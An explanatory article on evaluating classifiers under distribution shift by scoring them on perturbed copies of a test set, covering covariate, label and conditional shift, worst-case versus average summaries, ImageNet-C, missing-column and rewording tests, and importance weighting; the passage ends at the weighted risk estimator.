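# Worst-case and average-case testing of classifiers on perturbed test sets

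## What the test is for and how it works in outline

Testing a classifier on perturbed test sets estimates how well it will work on data that differ from the data its developers collected. A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case, such as a chest X-ray, and assigns the case to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The tester makes many altered copies of a test set, each representing an assumed change in the data, scores the classifier on every copy, and reports the average and lowest scores.

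Ordinary evaluation uses one unaltered test set. Developers randomly split a collection of cases with known classes, train the classifier on one part and hold back the other as the test set. Accuracy is the share of held-back cases that the classifier gets right. Loss is a more general measure that gives each prediction a penalty depending on the true class. Under 0–1 loss, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is one minus the accuracy. Many medical studies instead report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen case with the disease above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

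Developers want to know a classifier's risk, which is its expected loss $E_P[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the true class, $f$ the classifier, $\ell$ the loss and $P(X,Y)$ the probability distribution that the cases come from. Nobody can compute the risk without knowing $P$, and LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from a French computing laboratory, gives the error on the test set as a simple estimate. This estimate assumes that all cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, an assumption that *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) states for training data. Held-out accuracy therefore estimates accuracy only under $P$. A larger test set makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't help at a hospital where the distribution is different.

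How much this matters varies from place to place. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from others. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. On images from Indiana, neither network did significantly worse than on new images from its own training source.

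*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives several reasons why the obvious remedy, collecting labelled data in more places, often fails. It is expensive, and some data cannot be collected at all. For example, a lender cannot ethically force customers to change their spending habits to test a loan model. Even with several datasets, a user who cannot say how they differ learns little about the next site. Perturbed copies of the test set use assumptions in place of the missing data.

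### Covariate, label and conditional shift

A distribution shift occurs when the data a classifier is used on has a different distribution from the data used to train and test it. The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ can be factored as $P(X)P(Y|X)$ or as $P(Y)P(X|Y)$, and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, changes while $P(Y|X)$ stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then applied to an older population. The risk at a given age stays the same, but more of the patients are old.

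In a label shift the frequency of the classes, $P(Y)$, changes while $P(X|Y)$ stays the same. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images that Zech and colleagues used, against 1.2% of the NIH images. If pneumonia looked the same on film in both places, and nothing else differed, that would be a pure label shift. (Other things did differ. The mean age of the patients was 63.2 at Mount Sinai and 46.9 at the NIH.)

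A conditional shift is a change in how some variables depend on others. For example, the symptoms of Covid-19 changed between the delta and omicron variants. In *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission*, Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2022) compared 4,990 vaccinated people who fell ill in Britain while delta was dominant with 4,990 similar people who fell ill while omicron was. Loss of smell affected 52.7% of the delta group and 16.7% of the omicron group. Because $P(X|Y)$, the distribution of symptoms given infection, had changed, a classifier that relied heavily on loss of smell would probably have missed many omicron infections, however common the disease was at the time.

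The term "conditional shift" has no settled meaning. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses it only for changes in $P(X|Y)$ and calls changes in $P(Y|X)$ "concept shift", as when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis. The broad sense of "conditional shift" covers both, as well as changes in narrower dependences, such as how often doctors order a blood test for patients of a given age.

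Real shifts tend to be mixtures, and Butler and colleagues consider mixtures the normal case in healthcare. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. An American online retailer wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training data came from customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the firm, which had never offered more than 20% off, launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. The promotion drew a different mix of customers, which is a covariate shift. It also changed how discounts related to leaving. Large email discounts had been associated with a higher chance of leaving, but after the promotion they were associated with a lower one. The AUC of a neural network fell from 0.729 to 0.676.

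### The protocol

The classifier stays fixed from beginning to end. The tester then works through five steps.

1. Choose one or more perturbation models. A perturbation model is a stated rule, with adjustable parameters, that turns the test set into an altered one.
2. Fix the shift set, meaning all the parameter settings that the test allows for, and a weighting, which gives each shift in the set a probability.
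3. Make $K$ perturbed copies of the test set, each with the parameters fixed at one setting.
4. Score the classifier on each copy.
5. Report the average and the minimum of the $K$ scores.

The tester needs judgement mainly to choose the perturbation models and the shift set. Duan and colleagues suggest several rules for tabular data. To imitate entry into a new market, the tester resamples the cases so that some regions or customer groups become more common. To imitate faults in data collection, the tester adds noise to some features or blanks them out. Corruption benchmarks for images apply the same idea to photographs. To imitate a conditional shift, the tester redefines the rule that assigns the labels.

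Testers should choose which changes to simulate based on what could plausibly change, and the visible differences between two datasets can be misleading about that. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so the investigators try the standard correction for covariate shift, but it doesn't help. The model fails because the second hospital's monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient. A tester who had simulated only a change in the mix of patients would also have missed this failure.

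*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example of the first two steps. Its classifier predicts a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result if there is one. The order itself helps predict the disease because doctors order the test more often for people who seem ill. Hospitals differ in testing policy, so the perturbation model changes the probability of an order. It adds $\delta_1$ to the log-odds of an order for sick patients and $\delta_0$ for healthy ones, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$. At $\delta_0=\delta_1=0$, the data keep their original distribution. At $\delta_1=-1$, a sick patient who had a 50% chance of a test now has a chance of about 27%.

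Each pair $(\delta_0,\delta_1)$ is one shift, and the permitted pairs make up the shift set. If every pair were permitted, the worst case would be a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. No such hospital exists, so a score for it would be useless. Thams and colleagues therefore restrict the pairs to a bounded region. The size of that region limits the severity of the shifts, meaning how strongly they change the data. The tester can make the copies in this example without new records by giving each existing case an importance weight, which makes it count for more or less.

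For other perturbation models, the parameters may be a poor measure of severity. Duan and colleagues recommend using the proxy A-distance instead. This involves training a simple classifier to tell cases in the original test set from cases in the perturbed copy, measuring its error rate $\varepsilon$ on new cases, and computing $d=2(1-2\varepsilon)$. The distance $d$ is about 0 when the two sets are indistinguishable ($\varepsilon \approx 0.5$) and approaches 2 when they are easy to tell apart.

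Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that a tester can change how often events occur in a dataset but cannot evaluate the model in situations the dataset doesn't contain. For example, a tester cannot use emergency department records to reliably estimate a model's performance in an intensive care unit, where some events happen that never happen in an emergency department. Adding noise or blanking out features does create new inputs, but only of the kinds someone has written a rule to produce.

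Some notation makes the two summaries exact. Let $S$ be the shift set, $s$ a single shift in it, and $\pi(s)$ the probability that the weighting gives to $s$. Let $A(s)$ be the classifier's performance under shift $s$, usually its accuracy. Then

$$\text{average} = \sum_{s \in S} \pi(s)\,A(s), \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{s \in S} A(s).$$

For a continuous range of shifts, an integral replaces the sum. The average is the classifier's average-case performance, which is its expected score when the shift is drawn at random from $\pi$. If the tester also draws the $K$ settings at random from $\pi$, the plain mean of the $K$ scores estimates this average. The lowest score on any single copy is the worst-copy performance. When $S$ contains more than the $K$ shifts that the tester tried, an untested shift may give a lower score. Thams and colleagues, like others who work with losses, look for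 the highest expected loss over $S$. Under 0–1 loss, this is equivalent to looking for the lowest accuracy, because the highest loss is one minus the lowest accuracy.

### Two classifiers on five copies

Suppose a tester compares two classifiers on five copies and gives each copy the same weight. (The names A and B have nothing to do with the $A$ in $A(s)$.)

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Average | Worst |
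|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 60% | 82.2% | 60% |
| Classifier B | 82% | 81% | 80% | 79% | 78% | 80.0% | 78% |

A scores 2.2 points higher than B on average, but B scores 18 points higher on the worst copy. Both results are correct. A is better by seven or eight points on four copies but does far worse on copy 5, while B is mediocre on all five.

Both rankings also depend on choices from the second step of the protocol. If the tester raises the weight on copy 5 and keeps the weights on the other four copies equal, A's lead on the average shrinks, and it disappears once copy 5 carries about 29% of the weight. The weighting doesn't affect the worst-case ranking, but the shift set does. If the tester excludes copy 5 as too implausible, A's worst score becomes 86% and B's becomes 79%, and A leads on both measures. Duan and colleagues advise researchers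 to report the worst case alongside the average, and readers of such a report also need to know the weighting and the shift set.

### Neighbouring methods

Researchers use shift sets for training as well as for testing. In distributionally robust optimisation, the developer picks the model that has the smallest worst-case loss over a set of distributions. Duan and colleagues did this for the retailer, and the average AUC over six later months rose from 0.659 with ordinary training to 0.689. A perturbed-copy test leaves the model as it is. Subbaswamy and colleagues compare the tester to a third-party reviewer, and the method of Thams and colleagues needs only the classifier's loss on each test case, without access to the classifier itself. (That works because they reweight the cases. If a perturbation alters the inputs, the tester has to run the classifier again.)

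Detecting a shift after deployment is a separate task that needs data from the place of use, whereas a perturbed-copy test runs before any such data exist. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a monitoring system for a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The system compares incoming records with earlier ones in a rolling 14-day window, without waiting for patients' outcomes. It flagged a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19.

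Other methods estimate accuracy on a particular new dataset that has no labels. *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (2023) describes one such method, *Mandoline*, which combines labelled cases from the original source with unlabelled cases from the target to produce an estimate for that target. A perturbed-copy test uses no target data and covers a range of hypothetical targets.

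### Where the practice came from

Simulated change is an old tool in machine learning. STAGGER, a popular artificial problem from 1986, describes blocks by size, colour and shape, and the rule that defines the target class switches abruptly from, say, "small and red" to "green or circular". In 2007 Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva presented a general framework for such problems in *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments*. It mixes data sources, each with a fixed distribution, in proportions that vary over time. For a machine that is slowly breaking down, nearly all the readings come from the "working" source at first, and the share from the "failed" source grows until it takes over. STAGGER is the special case in which one source replaces another abruptly. The framework generates artificial data, and Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva left simulating changes in real data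 for later work.

Others soon used simulated change to compare classifiers. In *Assessing the Impact of Changing Environments on Classifier Performance*, Alaíz-Rodríguez and Japkowicz (2008) tested the belief that simple classifiers withstand change better than complex ones. Under mild changes in the population, the simple classifiers deteriorated more. Under severe changes, all of them deteriorated to about the same extent. The complex classifiers remained more accurate in both cases.

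Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva also pointed out that "an infinite amount of changes can be simulated" and that it is hard to say which are realistic, a difficulty that testers still face. Whether results on simulated shifts carry over to real ones is a separate, empirical question. Drummond, in *Making Evaluation Robust but Robust to What?*, proposed using cause and effect to choose which changes to test. Age, smoking and obesity are risk factors for a heart attack, and their frequency in the population drifts over the years. Chest pain and nausea are symptoms, and their relation to the heart attack should stay the same. The tester should therefore resample the data to vary the risk factors while preserving the link from disease to symptoms. Drummond opposed large changes to every variable at once, arguing that most classifiers would fail and that a test more rigorous than necessary is counterproductive.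 Fifteen years later, Thams and colleagues similarly argue that causal knowledge, where it exists, helps to decide which dependences may change and which should stay fixed.

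## Copies made by altering the inputs

The most direct way to make a perturbed copy is to change the input of each case and keep its label. A tester can blur photographs or add noise to them, blank out or scramble columns of a table, or reword questions for a language model. In symbols, a perturbation model $t_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ turns the test cases $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ into

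$$(t_\theta(x_1),y_1),\ \dots,\ (t_\theta(x_n),y_n).$$

The method is cheap because nobody has to label the altered cases, but it assumes that $y_i$ is still the right answer for $t_\theta(x_i)$.

### Whether the label survives

Some alterations change the right answer, which makes the original label wrong. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, give an example from arithmetic problems. A rewording may replace "30 minutes" with "half an hour", but not "8 days" with "72 hours", because 8 days is 192 hours. If 10% of the altered cases carry a wrong label, a classifier that answers every case correctly scores only 90%, and the tester counts the labelling errors as the classifier's.

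Other alterations leave the label correct but remove the evidence for it. With enough noise added to a photograph of a dog, the label "dog" is still correct, but nobody can see the dog. A low score on such images is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier, because no classifier could do much better.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six artificial ways and tested whether people could still recognise the objects in them. For example, "Mosaic" rebuilds a picture out of small tiles of similar colour, "Vertical Lines" redraws it as bent line segments, and "Stickers" covers it with patches of other images. Nineteen people in a darkened laboratory looked at distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and sorted them into 16 classes, such as "dog" or "chair". People did better than every model on the strongest Vertical Lines images, so the objects in those images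 were still recognisable.

Li and colleagues also trained a large neural network further on about 336,000 photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. The distorted images must therefore contain enough information to support at least this accuracy. The network still misclassified about a third of the Stickers images, and the test can't show whether the distortion had hidden the object or the network had failed to learn.

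With text, the usual practice is to have one language model write the rewordings and then check them with other models or human readers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between helping a living being and saving an object, used a fairly strict version of this. One model rewrote 285 questions, and two others judged, without seeing each other's verdicts, whether each rewrite kept the meaning, kept the task's constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. The researchers discarded any rewrite that either judge faulted, which left 262. They also read 50 rewrites themselves and found no change of meaning. If they picked those 50 at random, finding no errors is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

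People can check only a sample of a large test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers 53,966 questions and describes rewording that many by hand as infeasible.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an extra sentence before the question instead of rewording it, because rewording can change its meaning. For example, they add a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a subtraction problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The extra sentence has to stay on topic, have no bearing on the answer, and do more than restate the question. They test each requirement separately.

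### An early experiment with scrambled attributes

*Robustness of Classifiers to Changing Environments* (Abbasian, Drummond and colleagues, 2010) examines which learning algorithms are most robust when an attribute loses its influence on the class. In the paper's example, age may once have predicted type 2 diabetes well, but it is less predictive now that many children have the disease.

The six datasets were Adult, Letter, Nursery, Connect-4, Breast Cancer and Vote, all from the public UCI repository. They had between 8 and 42 attributes and between 2 and 26 classes. The eight algorithms were a decision tree (J48), three ensembles that combine many simple classifiers (Random Forest, Bagging and AdaBoost), Naive Bayes, logistic regression, a neural network and nearest neighbour, which gives a new case the class of the most similar known cases.

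For each dataset they picked the five attributes that carried the most information about the class. The basic measure is information gain. For a class $Y$ and an attribute $Z$ it is

$$\text{Gain}(Y,Z)=H(Y)-\sum_v P(Z=v)\,H(Y\mid Z=v),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the class is certain. The gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class from learning the attribute's value. Abbasian and colleagues used a variant, the gain ratio, which also takes account of how finely the attribute divides the data.

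In one study, researchers trained each algorithm on unaltered data. They then changed one attribute at a time in 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test cases. They replaced a category with a different one chosen at random, and a number with a random number between the attribute's lowest and highest values. Each case keeps its label, but the attribute now has a different relation to the class, so the change is a conditional shift.

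The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, over the five levels of change and over the attributes that mattered.

| Algorithm | Adult | Letter | Nursery | Connect-4 | Vote | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | −0.3 | 9.2 | 13.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Neural network | −0.4 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| AdaBoost | 9.9 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 4.2 | 22.6 | 11.1 |
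| Random Forest | 12.3 | 8.7 | 14.9 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 12.6 |
| Bagging | 7.9 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 9.2 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 32.8 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 3.4 | 14.2 |
| Logistic regression | 26.3 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |
| Decision tree | 29.4 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 9.4 | 28.2 | 19.1 |

The Breast Cancer dataset is missing because the algorithms did barely better on it than always predicting the more common class, so scrambling an attribute had little effect.

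Abbasian and colleagues concluded that algorithms that rely on many attributes tend to be more robust, because scrambling a single attribute rarely changes the decision. They acknowledged that this explanation is incomplete, since naive Bayes and logistic regression use every attribute and still did badly.

The design also complicates the ranking. Abbasian and colleagues note that J48 uses the gain ratio to choose its own attributes, so the test may target the decision tree's weakest point. They don't discuss a second problem, which is that replacing every value of a two-valued attribute with a different one swaps the two values. The attribute is then as informative as before, but its relationship to the class is reversed. This probably matters for the Vote data, which record yes-or-no votes in the US Congress. At the 100% level there, Bagging's accuracy fell 50 points from about 96%, leaving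 it slightly worse than a coin toss. Attributes that merely carried no information would be unlikely to have that effect.

### The level and the drop

AdaBoost has the smallest drop in the Letter column, 0.2 points, but it had almost no accuracy to lose. It classified only 6.9% of the unaltered test cases correctly, when blind guessing among 26 letters would get about 4%. Random Forest lost 8.7 points and still got about 72% right. A report of the results has to include both the drop and the final accuracy, because the drops alone would make AdaBoost look best and the final accuracies alone wouldn't show that Random Forest had lost anything. Abbasian and colleagues say that a robust algorithm needs a small drop and a competitive initial accuracy, and they suggest plotting one against the other.

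The same problem turns up in self-driving research. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested programs that predict where nearby road users will move. In one test they deleted road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour. They gave each program a quality score, which compares its errors with those of a crude baseline, and a stability score, which compares its errors with those it makes on unaltered inputs. The baseline, which ignores the map and all other road users, came second of five on stability, at 0.954, but last on quality, at 1.0 against 3.1 for the best program.

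A drop in performance is also hard to interpret because the altered task may be harder or easier than the original. In the artificial test domains used by Alaiz-Rodríguez and Japkowicz, a changed environment could make the task simpler or more complex. They proposed a metric that accounts for the change in difficulty and used it to judge their classifiers.

Some algebra shows why a correction is needed. Alongside the classifier's accuracy $A(s)$, let $A^*(s)$ be the best accuracy that any classifier could reach under shift $s$, and let $s_0$ stand for no shift. Then

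$$A(s_0)-A(s)=\big[A^*(s_0)-A^*(s)\big]+\big[(A^*(s)-A(s))-(A^*(s_0)-A(s_0))\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in the task's difficulty, and the second is the growth in the classifier's shortfall from the best possible accuracy, $A^*$. Suppose the classifier scores 85% before and after the change, while $A^*$ rises from 90% to 95%. The drop in the classifier's accuracy is zero, but its shortfall has doubled from 5 points to 10. Nobody knows $A^*$ exactly, but training a new model on altered data, as Li and colleagues did, gives a rough lower estimate.

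### ImageNet-C

For years the standard robustness test in computer vision was ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure performance under common corruptions rather than under changes that an attacker picks to do the most harm.

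*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) lists the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Three are kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) and four are kinds of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom). Snow, frost, fog and brightness imitate weather and light. The other four are elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression and changes in contrast. Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 perturbed copies of the 50,000-image test set.

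The corruptions differ in difficulty, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each classifier's errors by those of a baseline, AlexNet, a well-known neural network from 2012. Let $E^f_{c,v}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $v$. The corruption error and its mean over the 15 corruptions are

$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{v=1}^{5}E^f_{c,v}}{\sum_{v=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,v}},\qquad \text{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}^f_c .$$

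An mCE of 1, or 100%, means the classifier does about as badly as AlexNet, and lower is better. Suppose AlexNet gets 80% of noisy images wrong and 40% of brightened ones. A classifier with error rates of 40% and 20% has a corruption error of 50% on both. Cutting either error rate by 4 points would lower the corruption error by 5 points for noise but 10 for brightness, so the normalisation gives more weight to the corruptions that AlexNet handled well.

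The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), also defines a relative corruption error, which measures the drop:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{v}\big(E^f_{c,v}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{v}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,v}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

A classifier that gets 90% of clean photographs wrong and 91% of corrupted ones does very well on this measure, just as AdaBoost did on the Letter data. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative robustness between AlexNet and the later, much more accurate ResNet networks. The later networks were more accurate on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate on images in general.

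Published ImageNet-C scores are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives both the mCE and the plain average error, and notes that papers have prepared the images in slightly different ways. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) drops the AlexNet normalisation and reports mean accuracy over 19 corruptions instead of 15.

Modern models do well on the benchmark. Li and colleagues tested 58 of them on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% and fell only a little as severity rose, and the better models were hard to tell apart. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a vision model from Meta, still includes the test and reports that, among the models compared, Meta's was the most robust to the corruptions.

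But the training data for many of these models may have included the corruptions. The 2018 rule was that nobody should train a network on any of the 75 corruptions. Developers could follow that rule with a curated training set, but photographs from the open web include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images. When Li and colleagues searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions, they easily found pictures that looked like ImageNet-C. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance from LAION was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to their own distortions.

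Deliberately adding altered images to the training data, known as augmentation, causes the same problem. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that augmentations meant to improve robustness raised ImageNet-C scores only because they resembled its corruptions. One response was ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten more corruptions chosen to look different from the originals.

Whether the overlap spoils the test depends on what the tester wants to know. If a camera will produce blurred pictures and the model has trained on them, its score on blur is still a fair estimate of how it will perform with that camera. But the score doesn't measure how the model would handle a corruption absent from its training data, which is what ImageNet-C was meant to test. It is still unclear how much of a modern model's score comes from familiarity. Finding similar images in the training data doesn't settle the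 question, and Li and colleagues concede that a near-perfect score could also reflect real skill at generalising. On their unfamiliar distortions, the best models matched or beat the best human observers, which suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation.

### Tables with missing columns

In tabular data a common fault is a missing column. A sensor breaks, or a hospital stops recording a measurement. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, tested 24 models on 12 datasets by removing columns from the test data. The models need a value in every column, so the tester fills the gap with the column's mean in the training data, or with its most frequent category. Cheng and colleagues avoided zeros and other arbitrary values because these would add a shift of their own. (The random numbers that Abbasian and colleagues used do exactly that. A blank tells the classifier nothing,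 while a random number can mislead it.)

The experiments removed one column at a time, then several in order of relevance to the label, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and then random sets of columns. Removing a column that correlated strongly with the label reduced performance more than removing one that correlated weakly, and removing an irrelevant column sometimes improved performance. The sum of the removed columns' correlations with the label had a correlation of 0.74 with the loss of performance.

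On tasks with two classes, XGBoost, a popular ensemble of decision trees, lost 7.6% of its original accuracy when 20% of the columns were removed. CatBoost, a similar method, lost 3.5%, and a neural network called NODE lost only 0.9%. However, NODE ranked 22nd of the 24 models before the removal and 23rd afterwards. Cheng and colleagues observe that some models' robustness comes with a loss of ordinary performance.

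Models trained directly on the reduced tables did consistently better on reduced test data than models trained on the full tables. Some of the loss therefore comes from the classifiers' dependence on the removed columns, not just from the missing information.

### Reworded questions

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions is a classifier, and a tester can perturb its test set by rewording the questions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tested seven small open models this way on eight tasks, such as deciding which of two statements is sarcastic. They took 20 rewordings of each question from existing hand-checked collections. Accuracy on the original wording differed from average accuracy over the rewordings by up to 15 points, in either direction. Model rankings also changed. On questions about cause and effect, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model beat the 4-billion-parameter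 one on the original wording but lost to it over the rewordings.

Even hand-checked rewordings can contain errors. One original question in Jo and Wilson's examples asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The sample rewording offers "bear" and "wear", which both rhyme with it. That may be only a misprint, but it shows that a one-letter error can invalidate a label.

Jo and Wilson tested two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on five rewordings of each question. The differences were smaller, up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. Results for newer models are mixed. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) attributes a substantial share of errors on multiple-choice tests to wording and finds that frontier models are also sensitive to it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports no statistically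 reliable change in the choices of four models on its 262 accepted rewrites.

Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Their "worst" figure, worst-version performance, is the share of problems for which a model answers the original and every rewording correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it was far below the reported accuracy. The last two columns of the table follow from the first two.

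| Model | Accuracy on original wording | Worst-version performance | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 56.8 | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 55.2 | 59% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 15.2% | 71.0 | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 45.6 | 94% |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording. Those models did lose the most points, but they also started with more. Mistral-7B lost a far larger share of its correct answers than GPT-OSS-20B did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each of the eight models lost between 71% and 88% of its correct answers, and the weak models did not clearly lose a smaller share.

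How much of this loss reflects model errors depends on whether the original labels are still correct for the reworded problems. A language model checked every rewording, and no human validated its judgements. When Thakur and colleagues used other models for the writing, checking and grading, the average loss fell from 45.9 points to between 34 and 36, while the ranking of the eight models barely changed. The most damaging edit, after which 48.9% of previously correct answers became incorrect, turns a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the printed example, about the thickness of four books, the visible part of the reworded problem asks for the thicknesses without giving any measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information, which is correct if the omitted part also lacks the measurements.

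The most harmless edit gives a safer estimate of how often altering the input causes errors. Adding blank space can't change the solution to an arithmetic problem, but it made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong.

### Choosing the severity

In every test described above, the researchers had to decide how strongly to change the data. Abbasian and colleagues varied the share of altered cases, and Cheng and colleagues varied the share of missing columns. Li and colleagues set their strongest distortion level so that either people or a standard vision model did no better than chance, and spaced the other levels so that accuracy declined gradually.

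These scales aren't interchangeable, and a value on one of them may be a poor guide to difficulty. Removing 20% of the columns is a mild change if they are irrelevant and a severe one if they include the best predictor. The proxy A-distance has a similar weakness. A small grey dot in the corner of every photograph would let a simple classifier separate the altered set from the original perfectly, giving the maximum distance of 2, but would hardly make the dogs harder to recognise. For reworded questions, both the kind of edit and the number of versions matter. With one rewording per problem, Thakur and colleagues found only 30% of the problems on which they eventually saw an answer flip, and with ten they found 93%.

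Which classifier does better can depend on which level of alteration is reported, or on whether the levels are averaged. On the Nursery data, Bagging lost 3.1 points and nearest neighbour 3.8 when Abbasian and colleagues altered 20% of the cases, but Bagging lost 22.7 and nearest neighbour 21.7 when they altered all of them. Averaged over the five levels, both lost 13.0. These differences are small, but those in TabFSBench are large. The table shows where five of its 24 models ranked on two-class tasks as Cheng and colleagues removed more columns. ModernNCA is a neural method that compares a case with similar ones, and TabLLM is a language model adapted to tables.

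| Columns removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 1st | 22nd | 24th | 24th | 23rd |
| CatBoost | 2nd | 1st | 4th | 5th | 5th |
| XGBoost | 3rd | 13th | 23rd | 23rd | 24th |
| TabLLM | 9th | 7th | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| NODE | 22nd | 23rd | 20th | 16th | 14th |

A tester who stopped at 20% would recommend CatBoost, and one who went straight to 80% would recommend TabLLM. An average over all the levels depends on how many mild and severe ones the tester included. The extremes are uninformative because with no change the test is an ordinary one, and with every column filled in by its mean all the rows are identical, so a classifier cannot tell them apart.

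Knowing how a classifier will be used can narrow the range of severities to test. A factory's maintenance records, for instance, show how many sensors tend to be out of order at once, and a test with 80% of them missing is irrelevant if the plant would shut down before that point. When the intended use is unknown, a separate score for each severity lets readers find the results that apply to them.

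## Copies made by changing the mix of cases

A tester can also change how much each case counts without changing the case itself. To imitate a hospital with older patients, the tester gives the older patients in the test set more weight and the younger ones less. The inputs stay the same, so the labels are as reliable as before and the tester doesn't need to run the classifier again.

### Weights and resampling

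Let $P$ be the distribution that the test set came from and $Q$ the shifted one. If there are finitely many possible cases $(x,y)$, the classifier's expected loss under $Q$ is

$$E_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)]=\sum_{x,y}Q(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)=E_P[w(X,Y)\,\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $P(x,y)$. The ratio $w(x,y)=Q(x,y)/P(x,y)$ is the importance weight. A case with a weight of 2 is twice as common under $Q$ as under $P$. The expected loss under the shifted distribution therefore equals the expected weighted loss under the original distribution, from which the tester has a sample. The step is valid only if $P(x,y)$ is above zero wherever $Q(x,y)$ is.

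The weight is simpler when only one factor of the distribution changes. In a covariate shift, $P(Y|X)$ stays the same and cancels, which leaves $w=Q(x)/P(x)$. *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* describes using this weight to train a classifier for a new distribution. In a label shift, $P(X|Y)$ stays the same and cancels, which leaves $w=Q(y)/P(y)$.

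With $n$ test cases, losses $\ell_i$ and weights $w_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat R_Q=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

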